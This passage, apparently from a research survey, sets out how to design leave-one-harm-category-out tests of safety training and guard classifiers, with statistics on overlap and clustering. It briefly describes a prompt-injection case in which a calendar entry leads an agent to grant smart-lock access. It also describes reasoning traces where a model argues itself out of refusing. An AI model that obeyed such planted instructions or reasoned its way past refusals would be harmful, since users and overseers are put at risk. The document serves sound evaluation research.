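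distance of c = 1 − the highest cosine similarity between e(c) and e(k), over all categories k that remain in training

Suppose investment scams and phishing each have a sibling subcategory with a similarity of 0.90. If all fraud is left out of training, the nearest remaining category to phishing might be hacking, at 0.85, while the nearest to investment scams might be at only 0.55. Leaving out all fraud would then make the phishing test slightly harder and the investment scam test much harder. The worked hierarchy above doesn't show these differences because it gives every subcategory the same refusal rates.

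Distance may be one reason why Islam and Surdeanu's guard model performed much better when trained without fraud than when trained without copyright violations. Fraud seems to resemble more of the other harms than copying a protected text does, but this explanation is a guess without a measured distance and a size-matched control. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) left out one jailbreak strategy at a time. They explained the results by siblings in some cases, by distance in another and by the size of the training set in a third. Each explanation is plausible, but five results are too few to distinguish between them.

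Embeddings are safer for describing a split than for making one. Kim and colleagues chose their categories from human labels, partly so that the split wouldn't depend on the same kind of representation as the evaluation. Embeddings may also group prompts by vocabulary, so a harmful question about medicines can lie close to a harmless one, while two requests to deceive people can lie far apart if one concerns a bank and the other an election.

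Removing the siblings one at a time, nearest first, would show whether the model needs many related examples or a single close one. If the refusal rate for phishing drops from 0.95 to 0.78 after the first removal, the other three siblings were contributing little. If the rate falls evenly with each removal, every sibling helped. To keep the number of prompts equal, the evaluator can replace the removed prompts with ones from distant categories, if some were held in reserve.

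### The number of independent results

Exclusion gaps vary between categories, so an average over a few of them is uncertain. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their average over n independent categories is 0.15/√n, which is 0.043 for the 12 broad categories. The range within two standard errors of the average gap of 0.23 is about 0.14 to 0.32.

Leaving out subcategories instead produces 60 gaps, so the standard error of the mean gap would be 0.15/√60, or about 0.019. But this formula assumes the 60 results are independent, and results for subcategories of the same category usually aren't. A model that does badly on one kind of fraud will probably do badly on others. Fields that use grouped cross-validation, which leaves out whole groups of related data, face the same difficulty.

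The standard correction is the design effect, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety benchmarks:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines this correlation as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect. With five subcategories per parent and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 subcategories have an effective sample size of 60/3 = 20. The standard error is 0.15/√20 = 0.034.

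| Correlation among siblings | Design effect | Effective number of subcategories | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 0.019 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 30 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 0.043 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls its version of the correction a "sliding scale" between the case where every subcategory counts separately and the case where the five sibling subcategories all repeat one result.

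Splitting the same parent categories into more subcategories soon stops helping much. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of categories cannot exceed 12/0.5 = 24. Fifty subcategories per parent would require 600 training runs, one for each omission, and reduce the standard error only from 0.034 to 0.031. Adding new parents would help more, if there are enough distinct harms to fill them.

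The corrected error may still be too small when the evaluator estimates it from only 12 parents. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for this kind of correction. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8 to 12% of the time. An evaluator with 12 categories should therefore be cautious about a result just past the threshold.

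The number of test prompts limits what we can conclude about any single subcategory. With 100 prompts, the difference between refusal rates of 0.98 and 0.95 is three answers. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.026, almost as large as the difference. Prompts are also often variations on a few templates. By Kaur's formula, 100 prompts in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. An average over many subcategories can still be informative, but a ranking of subcategories by such small differences would mostly reflect noise.

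### Merging the labels instead

In the worked hierarchy, leaving out a narrower category gave an easier test. Some studies report that finer categories make detection harder, but this doesn't contradict that result, because those studies used finer labels without leaving any category out of training.

For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,018 reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a request before answering, from four open models that had at least partly complied with harmful requests. They sorted the 56,931 sentences under 16 labels by what each one does. For example, "refusal suppression" means that the model recognises that it should refuse and then argues itself out of it, and "performative safety" means that it adds a warning while still giving the harmful content.

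They then merged the labels in stages and scored several methods for reading them from the models' internal activations:

- The 6 groups were four kinds of harmful step, safety-preserving steps and neutral ones.
- The 3 groups were harmful, safety-preserving and neutral.
- The 2 groups were harmful and safe.

Scores rose as the labels became coarser. Simple probes reached a macro F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.46 to 0.50 with 16 labels and more than 0.85 with two. A method that compares average activations scored 0.30 to 0.42 with 16 labels and 0.70 to 0.80 with two.

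Merging the 16 labels into two raises the score because a classifier that confuses two kinds of harmful step is no longer marked wrong. Even with 16 labels, the correct one was among the probes' five best guesses for at least 97% of sentences. Equal weighting also gives rare labels a disproportionate effect on the score. Refusal suppression accounts for only 0.5% of the sentences but a sixteenth of the score.

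Coarse categories make classification easier, but they make generalisation harder when one is left out. The results of Kakkar and colleagues show how well a classifier can tell familiar behaviours apart, but they don't predict how it would treat an unfamiliar one.

Sibling categories can help a classifier recognise a left-out category, but they can also be used to test whether it tells similar categories apart. In the test set for *Shieldstral* (2026), a safety classifier, a language model writes one example that fits a category and another that fits only its sibling. The classifier has to accept the first and reject the second. A classifier that treated all fraud alike would do badly on this test, but treating all fraud alike would help it recognise phishing after training on every other kind of fraud. A high score on one of these tests is therefore no reason to expect a high score on the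 other.

### When to use a fine split and when a coarse one

A fine split is the better test when the evaluator expects new misuse to be a variant of something already in the training data. Developers who have covered many kinds of fraud will mostly face new kinds of fraud, and their models will have trained on related examples. Leaving out one subcategory imitates that situation. It also barely changes the size of the training set and, if each subcategory has enough test prompts, shows which ones are least well covered by training on related subcategories.

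A coarse split is better when the claim concerns harm in general, or when the misuse the evaluator worries about does not closely resemble anything in the training data. For example, the first models able to help with a new kind of weapon might receive requests unlike any their developers had collected. A gap of 0.03 from the fine split would be falsely reassuring in that case.

The coarse split also distinguishes better between training methods. Suppose a second method matches the original method's refusal rates of 0.98 and 0.95 in the first two rows of the worked hierarchy, but has a rate of 0.90 when only the other 11 categories remain. The fine split gives both methods a gap of 0.03, while the coarse split gives the original method a gap of 0.23 and the second a gap of 0.08.

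Kim and colleagues supplemented their decoder's training with simulated brain responses to the left-out objects. They compared two simulators, one of which had learned from other people's responses to those objects. Its simulations helped the decoder more than the other simulator's on every measure when a whole supercategory was left out. When only one category was left out, that advantage was no longer statistically significant on any measure.

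## What happens when a request belongs to several categories?

A request to "write malware that steals personal data" falls under both cybercrime and privacy violations. If a taxonomy allows only one label per prompt, the labeller might label this one cybercrime. An evaluator who later leaves out privacy will remove every prompt labelled privacy from the training data but keep this one. The model then learns to refuse a request to steal personal data, although the evaluator will describe privacy as unseen. As a result, the refusal rate on privacy will be too high and the exclusion gap too small.

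Overlap in the test set has the same effect. If the labeller had chosen privacy, the malware request could be among the privacy test prompts. A model trained on cybercrime can refuse it as a request for malware, even if it has learned nothing about privacy.

Splitting categories never reduces the share of prompts with several labels, and it can raise that share. If a prompt belongs to both cybercrime and privacy, splitting cybercrime into five subcategories leaves the prompt in at least one of them and still in privacy. Merging categories can lower the share but never raise it.

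### How often categories overlap

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, measured how often harm categories overlap in GuardZoo, their benchmark for guard models. They took 32,460 examples from nine existing data sets, including single prompts, conversations and records of AI agents using tools. They relabelled every example using 15 harm categories and allowed more than one label for each. Of the 16,423 unsafe examples, 5,776 (35.17%) belong to two or more categories.

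In one of these, a user asks an AI agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent obeys. The example has three labels: agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. Mo and colleagues group their categories into five broad domains, and each of these labels falls in a different one. If an evaluator tried to leave out the cyber domain by deleting only the examples whose first label belongs to it, this example could remain under another label.

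The overlap is this large even though Mo and colleagues had already merged some categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), which describes the small classifier with seven classes, reports a very different figure. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe prompts in the main part of its training data (0.05%) have two labels, and none do in the rest, even though three of its data sources are also used in GuardZoo. Fewer categories and the absence of agent records could explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the labeller, Llama Guard 3, an open guard model that rarely assigns more than one hazard label. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that measuring the real overlap would require new labels, with a separate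 decision about each category.

One label per prompt is therefore no evidence that a data set's categories are separate. Even careful labelling leaves room for dispute. Mo and colleagues first had three AI models from different companies label every example, and accepted the labels only if all three sets matched on both the safety verdict and the categories. The labels matched for 20,133 examples, and human annotators settled the other 12,327.

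Overlap also varies between categories. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky prompts for image generators, bloody violence often occurs together with disturbing content. Prompts about copyright infringement or illegal activities are less likely to have several labels, because the resulting images tend to show only one kind of risk. Ignoring overlap will therefore cause larger errors for some categories than for others, which can distort a ranking of categories by exclusion gap.

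### Removing 200 prompts or 350

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful prompts. The labeller filed 200 of them under fraud, and another 150 involve fraud but have a different label. These 150 might ask for a fake bank website (labelled cybercrime) or for personal details to use in a scam (labelled privacy).

An evaluator who removes only the 200 labelled prompts leaves 150 fraud prompts in training, or 43% of the total of 350. Strict exclusion removes every training item that touches the left-out category, whatever its label, so here it removes all 350. It also thins out the neighbouring categories:

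| Label | Prompts | Of these, involve fraud | Left after strict exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Cybercrime | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Privacy | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Misinformation | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Harmful advice | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All others | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 650 |

Strict exclusion removes 40% of the prompts from both the cybercrime and privacy categories, which are the most likely to teach the model something useful about fraud. This makes the test harder, because the model trains on no fraud prompts and on fewer prompts about the harms closest to fraud.

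Suppose the fully trained model refuses 95% of fraud test prompts, the model trained without the 200 labelled prompts refuses 90%, and the model trained under strict exclusion refuses 70%. The exclusion gap is 5 points when excluding by label and 25 points under strict exclusion. Some of the extra 20 points may come from having fewer prompts in neighbouring categories and a smaller training set.

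One more training run can separate these effects. The evaluator removes the 200 prompts labelled as fraud and another 150 that don't involve fraud, taking 60 from cybercrime, 40 from privacy, 30 from misinformation and 20 from harmful advice. This leaves 650 training prompts, with the same number under each label as in the strict version, but 150 of them still involve fraud. If the model trained on them refuses 86% of the test prompts, then 4 of the 20 points come from having fewer prompts in the neighbouring categories, and 16 come from removing the fraud-related prompts filed under other labels.

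The test prompts need the same attention. Suppose that 40 of 100 fraud test prompts also ask for hacking or private data:

| Test prompts | Refused by the fully trained model | Refused under strict exclusion | Exclusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 that also belong to another category | 39 | 38 | 2.5 points |
| 60 that involve fraud alone | 56 | 32 | 40 points |
| All 100 | 95 | 70 | 25 points |

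The model handles the mixed prompts almost perfectly, perhaps because it recognises the hacking, but it misses nearly half of the fraud-only prompts. Strict exclusion alone can't show this difference, since it only changes the training data.

### How two studies cleaned their splits

Two 2026 studies checked for overlap before testing models on a missing category. Both worked with one category at a time, so they only had to search that category's prompts for the harm they planned to test.

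Del Pinal and colleagues used Claude and Gemini to screen the prompts, removing two of 700 harassment prompts and none of 700 illegal-acts prompts. Each judge read every prompt separately and looked only for the harm to be tested. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs of categories that were far apart in meaning, so few removals were to be expected.

Orgad and colleagues had a harder task because some of their categories were closely related, such as malware and privacy violations. They removed weights instead of training a model to refuse, but overlap would have undermined their test in the same way. A judge model labeled each example in the source data with every category that applied. When they used malware answers to choose which weights to remove and then tested on privacy, they kept only the examples labeled as malware but not privacy, and checked by hand that no privacy examples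 remained. They also checked the privacy test prompts by hand and removed any that involved malware.

They ran a test only if at least 50 examples remained after this filtering, since smaller sets often damaged the model's general abilities. Pairs of categories with heavy overlap lose more examples and are more likely to fall below 50, so the pairs that appear in the results will tend to be the more distinct ones.

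Orgad and colleagues' procedure is the stronger of the two because it includes manual checks. Del Pinal and colleagues are also less clear about filtering the test set. Their detailed protocol describes removing training prompts that touch on the test category, while their discussion of limitations describes removing test items that belong to the training category. A clean split needs both steps.

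### What the screening can miss

Both procedures check for one named category, so they don't detect a third category, such as illegality, that connects the training prompts to the test prompts. One of Del Pinal and colleagues' chemical and biological test prompts asks where to buy party drugs. A model trained on harassment refused because helping "would be aiding in breaking the law". Harassment prompts can involve crimes too, such as threats or stalking. If the model learned from them to refuse illegal requests, it could refuse the drug request without learning anything about dangerous substances.

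The drug request also shows that a category can be broader than its name suggests. Most people would not think of party drugs as a chemical or biological threat, and a judge might not either. If the judges' definition of a category differs from the test set's, they can approve a training prompt that closely resembles a test prompt. Giving the judges several test prompts as examples would reduce this risk.

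The answers in the training data can leak as well. Del Pinal and colleagues describe screening the prompts, but their models also learned from the written refusals. One refusal to help ruin a co-worker's reputation appeals to "honesty and integrity". The test should reward a model for applying a general reason like this to new cases, so it isn't a leak. But a refusal that warned against spreading false news stories would teach the model directly about misinformation, even if the prompt never mentioned it. Evaluators should therefore screen the answers as well as the prompts.

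A count of zero also doesn't show that the judges would have noticed an overlap. The evaluator can check by planting prompts with known overlaps. If the judges find 18 of 20, they probably miss around a tenth of the real ones, provided the planted ones are equally hard to spot. Using two judges helps less if both make the same mistakes. Screening by topic won't remove similarities that come from a shared data source.

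A full leave-one-category-out test needs much more screening than either study did. In the fraud example, the evaluator has to search the 800 prompts outside the fraud category, then do the same for every other category. The simplest solution is to label each prompt once for every category, judging each category separately, and to reuse those labels each time a category is left out.

The evaluator must also decide how much fraud a prompt needs to contain to count as fraud. A request for a threatening message that happens to mention an unpaid invoice might not qualify. A looser definition could raise the number of removed prompts from 350 to 450, so the evaluator should report the definition and the number removed with the result.

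### Categories that are not topics

Some overlaps occur because a prompt combines two topics, such as malware and personal data. Others occur because a category doesn't describe a topic. *Opir* (2026), a family of safety classifiers, has 16 top-level categories, which include "cybersecurity" and "weapons of mass destruction" but also "criminal and illegal activity", "child safety" and "other or uncertain". *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) presents a benchmark that lists expert advice and government decision-making alongside malware and privacy. The benchmark also has separate categories for fraud and economic harm, although fraud is a method and economic harm is often its result.

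| The category is defined by | Example | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the help | Harmful advice | Any harmful act that someone could ask for advice about |
| The law | Criminal and illegal activity | Fraud, hacking, drugs, most violence |
| The victim | Child safety | Sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| The technique | Deception | Fraud, misinformation, theft of passwords |
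| The setting | Government decision-making | Privacy, discrimination |
| Nothing in particular | Other or uncertain | Anything the labeller couldn't place |

Harmful advice is the best-studied case. Cruz Filho and colleagues broadened AILuminate's specialized advice hazard to include harm that reaches people through advice. On their full benchmark, the classifiers caught only about 14% of the prompts in this category, with an F1 of about 0.20, and mostly labelled the rest as safe or as illicit acts. Advice on hiding income from the tax office, for example, is both advice and help with a crime. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that harmful advice behaves like a modifier of an act, and they recommend returning to the narrower definition and classifying advice on how to commit an act under that act.

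They argue that the definition must be at fault because the failure appears in models ranging from 4 million to 8 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the small models learned from the 8-billion-parameter model's labels and could have picked up the failure from it. On the part of the benchmark drawn from AILuminate, F1 scores also weren't clearly lower for harmful advice (about 0.29 to 0.42) than for illicit acts (about 0.30 to 0.38). The pattern of errors is better evidence. If a classifier detects the crime but misses the advice, the two labels describe different aspects of the same request.

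Overlap between categories makes harmful advice difficult to leave out. If the evaluator removes only prompts labeled as harmful advice, the model still trains on requests for help with the same acts, so we can learn little about advice from the small exclusion gap. Strict exclusion removes too much, because many requests for instructions could also count as requests for advice.

Illegality covers even more requests. AILuminate's predecessor focused on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions, so removing everything illegal from such a list would leave very little. OpenAI's broad "illicit" category makes up 67.13% of the safety prompts that Yuan and colleagues sampled, and the erotic, hateful and sensitive categories may contain more illegal requests.

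Evaluators should never use "other" as the left-out category, because knowing whether a model generalises to "other" wouldn't be useful. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini sorts every prompt into one of 11 harm categories or a group called "Other / not clearly harmful". Such a group can contain unusual fraud requests that the labeller didn't recognise, so an evaluator who is leaving out fraud should search that group first.

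A clear rule for choosing one label makes labelling more consistent, but even a correctly labelled request can still overlap with other categories. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous representations in safety-trained models, sorts harms by their mechanism or by what they threaten. It separates breaking into computers from abuse of personal data by non-technical means, so the malware request belongs with computer break-ins. However, the study assigns prompts by their category in an earlier benchmark instead of relabelling each one. If the malware request was filed under privacy there, it may still end up with the abuse of personal data.

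### Choosing how to handle the overlap

Strict exclusion is the right choice when the evaluator wants to claim that a model had no safety training on a harm. It works well for a clearly defined topic that overlaps moderately with other categories, such as fraud in the example above. When a category applies to most of the data, strict exclusion leaves a training set that is too small and too different from the original for a fair comparison.

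Dropping the overlapping test prompts shows how the model handles the harm when nothing else in the request signals that it is unsafe. This requires no new training, so there is little reason not to report the result alongside the one for all test prompts. The full set still matters because real requests often combine several harms. The main drawback of dropping prompts is a smaller test set. In GuardZoo, 2,259 unsafe examples belong only to the category for hate speech, discrimination and harassment, but only 70 belong to child abuse alone. With 70 prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

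The evaluator can replace the dropped prompts by writing new ones that fit only one category. The sibling pairs in the *Shieldstral* test set come close to this, but for a leave-one-category-out test, the new prompts would have to avoid every category that stays in training, not just one. Prompts written this way may also overlap categories less often than the requests people actually make.

For a modifier such as advice, it makes more sense to label the act and the modifier separately. Each prompt then has a topic, such as fraud or drugs, and a form, such as instructions or advice. The evaluator can leave out either one or a single combination:

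| Left out | What the model still trains on | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in every form | Instructions and advice on other topics | Whether refusal extends to a new topic |
| Advice on every topic | Instructions on every topic, including fraud | Whether refusal extends to a new form of request |
| Advice on fraud only | Instructions for fraud, advice on other topics | Whether the model can combine two things it has learned |

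Leaving out only advice on fraud is the easiest of these tests because the model has seen both parts. If the evaluator called this "leaving out harmful advice", readers could mistake it for the much harder test in the middle row.

Some data sets already have a second set of labels. Wang and colleagues assign each unsafe item to one of 15 categories and also rate every image, request and response on a five-level safety scale. An evaluator could leave out the most severe examples across all topics and test whether a model trained on milder ones still recognises them. Yuan and colleagues combine topic with the user's apparent intent. In their controlled experiments, safe-completion training notably improved safety on illicit requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful, and on hateful requests that were openly malicious. An average for each topic would have hidden this difference.

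Fifteen topics and five severity levels make 75 combinations, so an evaluator who wants 100 test prompts for each would need 7,500 prompts. Two or three levels are more realistic for most data sets. Separate labels for topic and form also don't resolve overlaps between two topics. The malware request is both cybercrime and a privacy violation, so leaving out either topic still requires strict exclusion.

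## What have other fields learned from leaving out groups of different sizes?

Biologists, chemists and computer-vision researchers also test models on groups left out of the training data, and they must also decide how large those groups should be. Statisticians have worked out when such a test measures what the researcher wants to know. Much of this work applies to harm categories, although a hazard list is a different kind of thing from a protein family.

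### Why random folds flatter a model

Cross-validation is the standard way to estimate how well a model will predict new data. The researcher divides the data into parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for every fold. If the folds are random, closely related examples end up in both the training and test data, and the model can score well just because the test examples resemble those it was trained on.

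In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) measured this effect for classifiers that identify drones by their radio signals. The public data set has only four continuous recordings of each of the two drone types he compared, each cut into many short segments. With a random split of the segments, a classifier told the two types apart with a macro F1 of 0.74. When Shulman left out one whole recording at a time, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. The classifier had learned to recognise the recordings, each of which had its own background noise.

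Shulman also simulated data in which no classifier could be more than about 65% accurate on a new recording. As the recordings became more distinctive, accuracy with random folds rose from 63% to 100%, while accuracy on left-out recordings fell from 62% to 49%. Shulman found that random folds inflate accuracy most when the task is hard and the group is easy to recognise. Harmful prompts written from a few templates could meet both conditions.

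Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that repeating a random split many times makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate still measures the wrong thing. In their example, 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. By the same reasoning, 12,000 prompts from 12 hazards are at most 12 cases for a claim about new hazards.

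### Matching the left-out group to the new cases

Baygin and colleagues advise researchers to decide what will be new when the model is used, then leave out that unit. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020) prove a general version of this rule in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*. Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate if each test fold has the same statistical relation to its training data as future cases will have to the data the model is trained on.

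One of their examples has two levels of groups, which fits a hazard taxonomy well. Suppose a model predicts how harmful people will find a prompt, and the rating is a sum of four parts:

rating = what the prompt's measured features predict + category effect + subcategory effect + prompt effect

Let the last three parts vary independently, with variances of 4, 2 and 3. With plenty of training data, a model can learn the effect of any category or subcategory it has seen, but it can't know the effect of one it hasn't. The best achievable squared error then depends on what is new:

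| What is new in use | Squared error | Split that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt from a familiar subcategory | 3 | Random folds |
| A subcategory of a familiar category | 2 + 3 = 5 | Leave out one subcategory |
| A whole category | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | Leave out one category |

If users will mostly send new prompts of familiar kinds, leaving out whole categories gives an estimated error of 9 when the correct value is 3. This is Rabinowicz and Rosset's main objection to the common advice that random folds are always wrong for related data. A developer who wants to know how often a released model will fail on everyday misuse should probably use a random split, with near-copies removed.

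Rabinowicz and Rosset also object to leaving out clusters even when the new cases will come from new clusters. The data then determine the number of folds, clusters of very different sizes can bias the estimate, and some clusters may not resemble the others at all. Hazard lists have all three problems. Rabinowicz and Rosset propose keeping the random folds and adding a correction calculated from the correlations in the data. But their formula only covers squared error and models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes. Language models don't make predictions this way, so a safety evaluator still has to leave the category out and retrain.

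The level of the split can also change which model looks best. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (Adin, Krainski and colleagues, 2023) compared two models of a simulated temperature series, one using an imperfect measurement of sunlight and the other using only the pattern of temperatures over time.

| Test | Measure | Sunlight model | Time-pattern model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out one time point | Mean squared error | 0.125 | 0.116 |
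| Leave out the most closely correlated points too | Mean squared error | 0.126 | 0.303 |
| Forecast the next 100 time points | Root mean squared error | 0.334 | 0.800 |

Leaving out single points favoured the time-pattern model, which filled gaps well but forecast poorly. Only leaving out larger groups favoured the model that forecast better. In this method, the researcher sets how many levels of correlated data to remove. Adin and colleagues suggest using three levels, or trying a series of values, when it is unclear how far the model will have to extrapolate. A safety evaluator with the same uncertainty could leave out a subcategory, then its category, then a group of categories.

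Geographers have a similar problem because neighbouring places resemble each other. *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models* (Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to leave out a block of adjoining places and often a strip of data around it. Strict exclusion works in much the same way for harm categories.

### Protein families, superfamilies and folds

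Protein researchers have long tested at several levels. *A study of structural properties on profiles HMMs* (2007) uses SCOP, a database that sorts parts of proteins into classes, folds, superfamilies and families. Members of a family are fairly close relatives. A superfamily joins families that probably share an ancestor, judging by their structure and function, even though their sequences don't make this obvious. Proteins with the same fold share an overall shape and may have little else in common.

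Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*, trained classifiers on 12,312 proteins to predict which of 1,195 folds a protein has. Their three test sets were increasingly distant from the training data. The table gives the accuracy of one neural network, with and without pretraining on about 32 million unlabelled sequences, and of a classifier built on a traditional method that aligns related sequences.

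| Test set | Closest relatives in training | Pretrained | Not pretrained | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (1,272 proteins) | Same family | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Superfamily (1,254) | Same superfamily, different family | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Fold (718) | Same fold, different superfamily | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The pretrained network scores very well on the family-level test and poorly on the fold-level test, although its task is the same in both. Pretraining helped most at the middle level, superfamily, where it added 30 percentage points, compared with 24 at the family level and 14 at the fold level. Pretraining may likewise help a safety-trained language model more with some left-out harm categories than with others.

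Rao and colleagues also left some protein families out of pretraining. Their most accurate model correctly predicted 45% of the amino acids in families included in pretraining and 30% in the left-out families. Safety evaluators can seldom leave categories out of pretraining, because they usually start from a model that someone else has pretrained.

The names of these tests can mislead. The "fold" test leaves out superfamilies but keeps every fold in training, since a classifier can't output a fold that was absent from its training data. *Protein Structure Tokenization* (2025) uses the same names, but its superfamily test puts 80% of each superfamily's proteins in training and 20% in testing. That split alone doesn't prevent a family from appearing in both sets, so the test may be easier than TAPE's superfamily test. "Tested at the category level" would be just as ambiguous for harms unless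 the evaluator states what was removed from training and what stayed.

Later researchers have kept testing on distantly related proteins but changed the task. In *PROTOCOL* (2026), the model receives a protein and searches a database for its relatives. Like a guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", it never has to name a group, so the researchers could keep every superfamily in the test set out of training. Distance still matters for newer models. *Beyond ESM2* (2024) reports that accuracy drops sharply for both ESM2, an earlier protein language model, and an improved model when the test proteins are less than 40% similar in sequence.

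### Image classes at growing distances

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, wanted to know how the distance between familiar and unfamiliar classes affects image recognition. They started with models trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection, and took new classes from a larger version of it. WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts compiled by linguists, supplied the distances. They used this measure of similarity between two classes a and b:

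similarity(a, b) = 2 × IC(s) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

Here s is the narrowest concept that includes both classes, and IC is the information content of a concept, defined as −log of the fraction of all concepts that fall under it. Two breeds of cat share a narrow concept with high information content, so they are very similar. A cat and a bridge share only a very broad concept, whose information content is near zero.

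For each new class, the researchers found the most similar of the 1,000 familiar classes. They ranked the new classes by this value and divided them into five levels of 1,000 classes each. All 31 models became less accurate with every level. The table shows three of them at the first three levels, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Familiar classes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
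| ResNet50, a standard network | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 |
| T2T-ViT, a transformer trained with labels | 81.3 | 69.2 | 63.9 | 59.7 |
| DINO, a ResNet50 trained without labels | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

DINO is the worst of the three on familiar classes and the best on all the unfamiliar ones. As in the temperature example, someone choosing a model by its score on familiar cases would have chosen badly for unfamiliar ones.

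Several parts of this design are worth copying. The levels have equal numbers of classes and similar numbers of images, so size can't explain the decline. The researchers dropped any new class that contained a familiar one, such as "cat" when "tiger cat" was in training. They also trained a ResNet50 fully on each level to check whether the distant classes were simply harder to recognise. The original model's features fell further behind the fully trained network as the classes became more distant, which is the same kind of evidence as an exclusion gap.

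This test is easier than a refusal test, however, because the researchers trained a new final classifier on labelled images from each level to measure how useful the model's existing features were for new classes. A model facing a left-out harm gets no such examples. The researchers also warn that models trained on large web collections may already have seen the "unseen" classes.

Sariyildiz and colleagues also built the levels from word embeddings instead of WordNet, and the distant levels became noticeably easier. They attribute this to the experts who built WordNet capturing similarity better than the embeddings did. No equivalent of WordNet exists for harms, so an evaluator who relies on embeddings should check by hand that the supposedly distant categories are distant.

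### Whole clusters of language tasks

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow written instructions for many tasks. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced the FLAN model, tests whether this helps with new kinds of task. One experiment left out three clusters of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering factual questions from memory, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

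They also removed the paraphrasing cluster from training when testing on natural language inference, and the reading comprehension with commonsense cluster when testing on commonsense reasoning, because each was too similar to the cluster being tested.

The researchers next trained on one of the seven remaining clusters, then two, and so on up to all seven. Average performance on the left-out clusters improved with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it hadn't levelled off by the seventh. Each new cluster also brought more tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety. A similar curve for harm categories, with the total number of prompts held constant, would connect the train-on-one-category test to the leave-one-category-out test and show whether training on a tenth category still improves a model's performance on an eleventh.

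*The Right Time Matters* (2024) tuned models on training data arranged in different orders. Models performed much better on the test tasks when similar data came early in training. This suggests that generalisation to "unseen" tasks depends partly on the most similar training data, which supports FLAN's decision to remove the closest clusters. Because order affects results, a safety evaluator should also keep the remaining prompts in the same order when training with and without a category.

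### Materials that are new in name only

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined whether leaving out a group makes a test hard. The models predicted the formation energy of materials, a measure of how stable a compound is compared with its separate elements. Each of the more than 700 tests left out every material that contained a certain element, contained any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or had a certain crystal symmetry.

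Most of these tests were easy. The tests measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. With one element left out, the best neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a much simpler model did so in 68%. The network still scored between 0.95 and 0.97 with the whole fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table left out, probably because the rows above and below contain similar elements. The main failures came when hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was left out.

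The tests based on crystal symmetry were even easier. If a researcher removes every cubic crystal, the training data still contain slightly stretched crystals that are almost cubic but belong to a different symmetry class. Harm categories have the same weakness when a small change in wording or purpose moves a request from one category to another.

Li and colleagues then compared where the training and test materials lay in the models' representation space. Most test materials in the easy tests lay in regions that the training data covered well, while most in the hard tests lay outside those regions. More data or longer training barely helped in the hard tests, and sometimes made the results worse. If the same is true of harms, a developer can't assume that adding thousands of prompts about familiar harms will fix a failure on a very different one.

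Some of the failures were only partial. The network consistently overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. For hydrogen compounds, the correlation was 0.7. A guard model could fail in a similar way by scoring most harmful prompts in a new category above the harmless ones but below its threshold for "unsafe". Its F1 would be low, but its area under the curve, which depends only on the ranking, would be high. Lowering the threshold might fix much of the problem, so it makes sense to report both scores.

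### What carries over to harm categories

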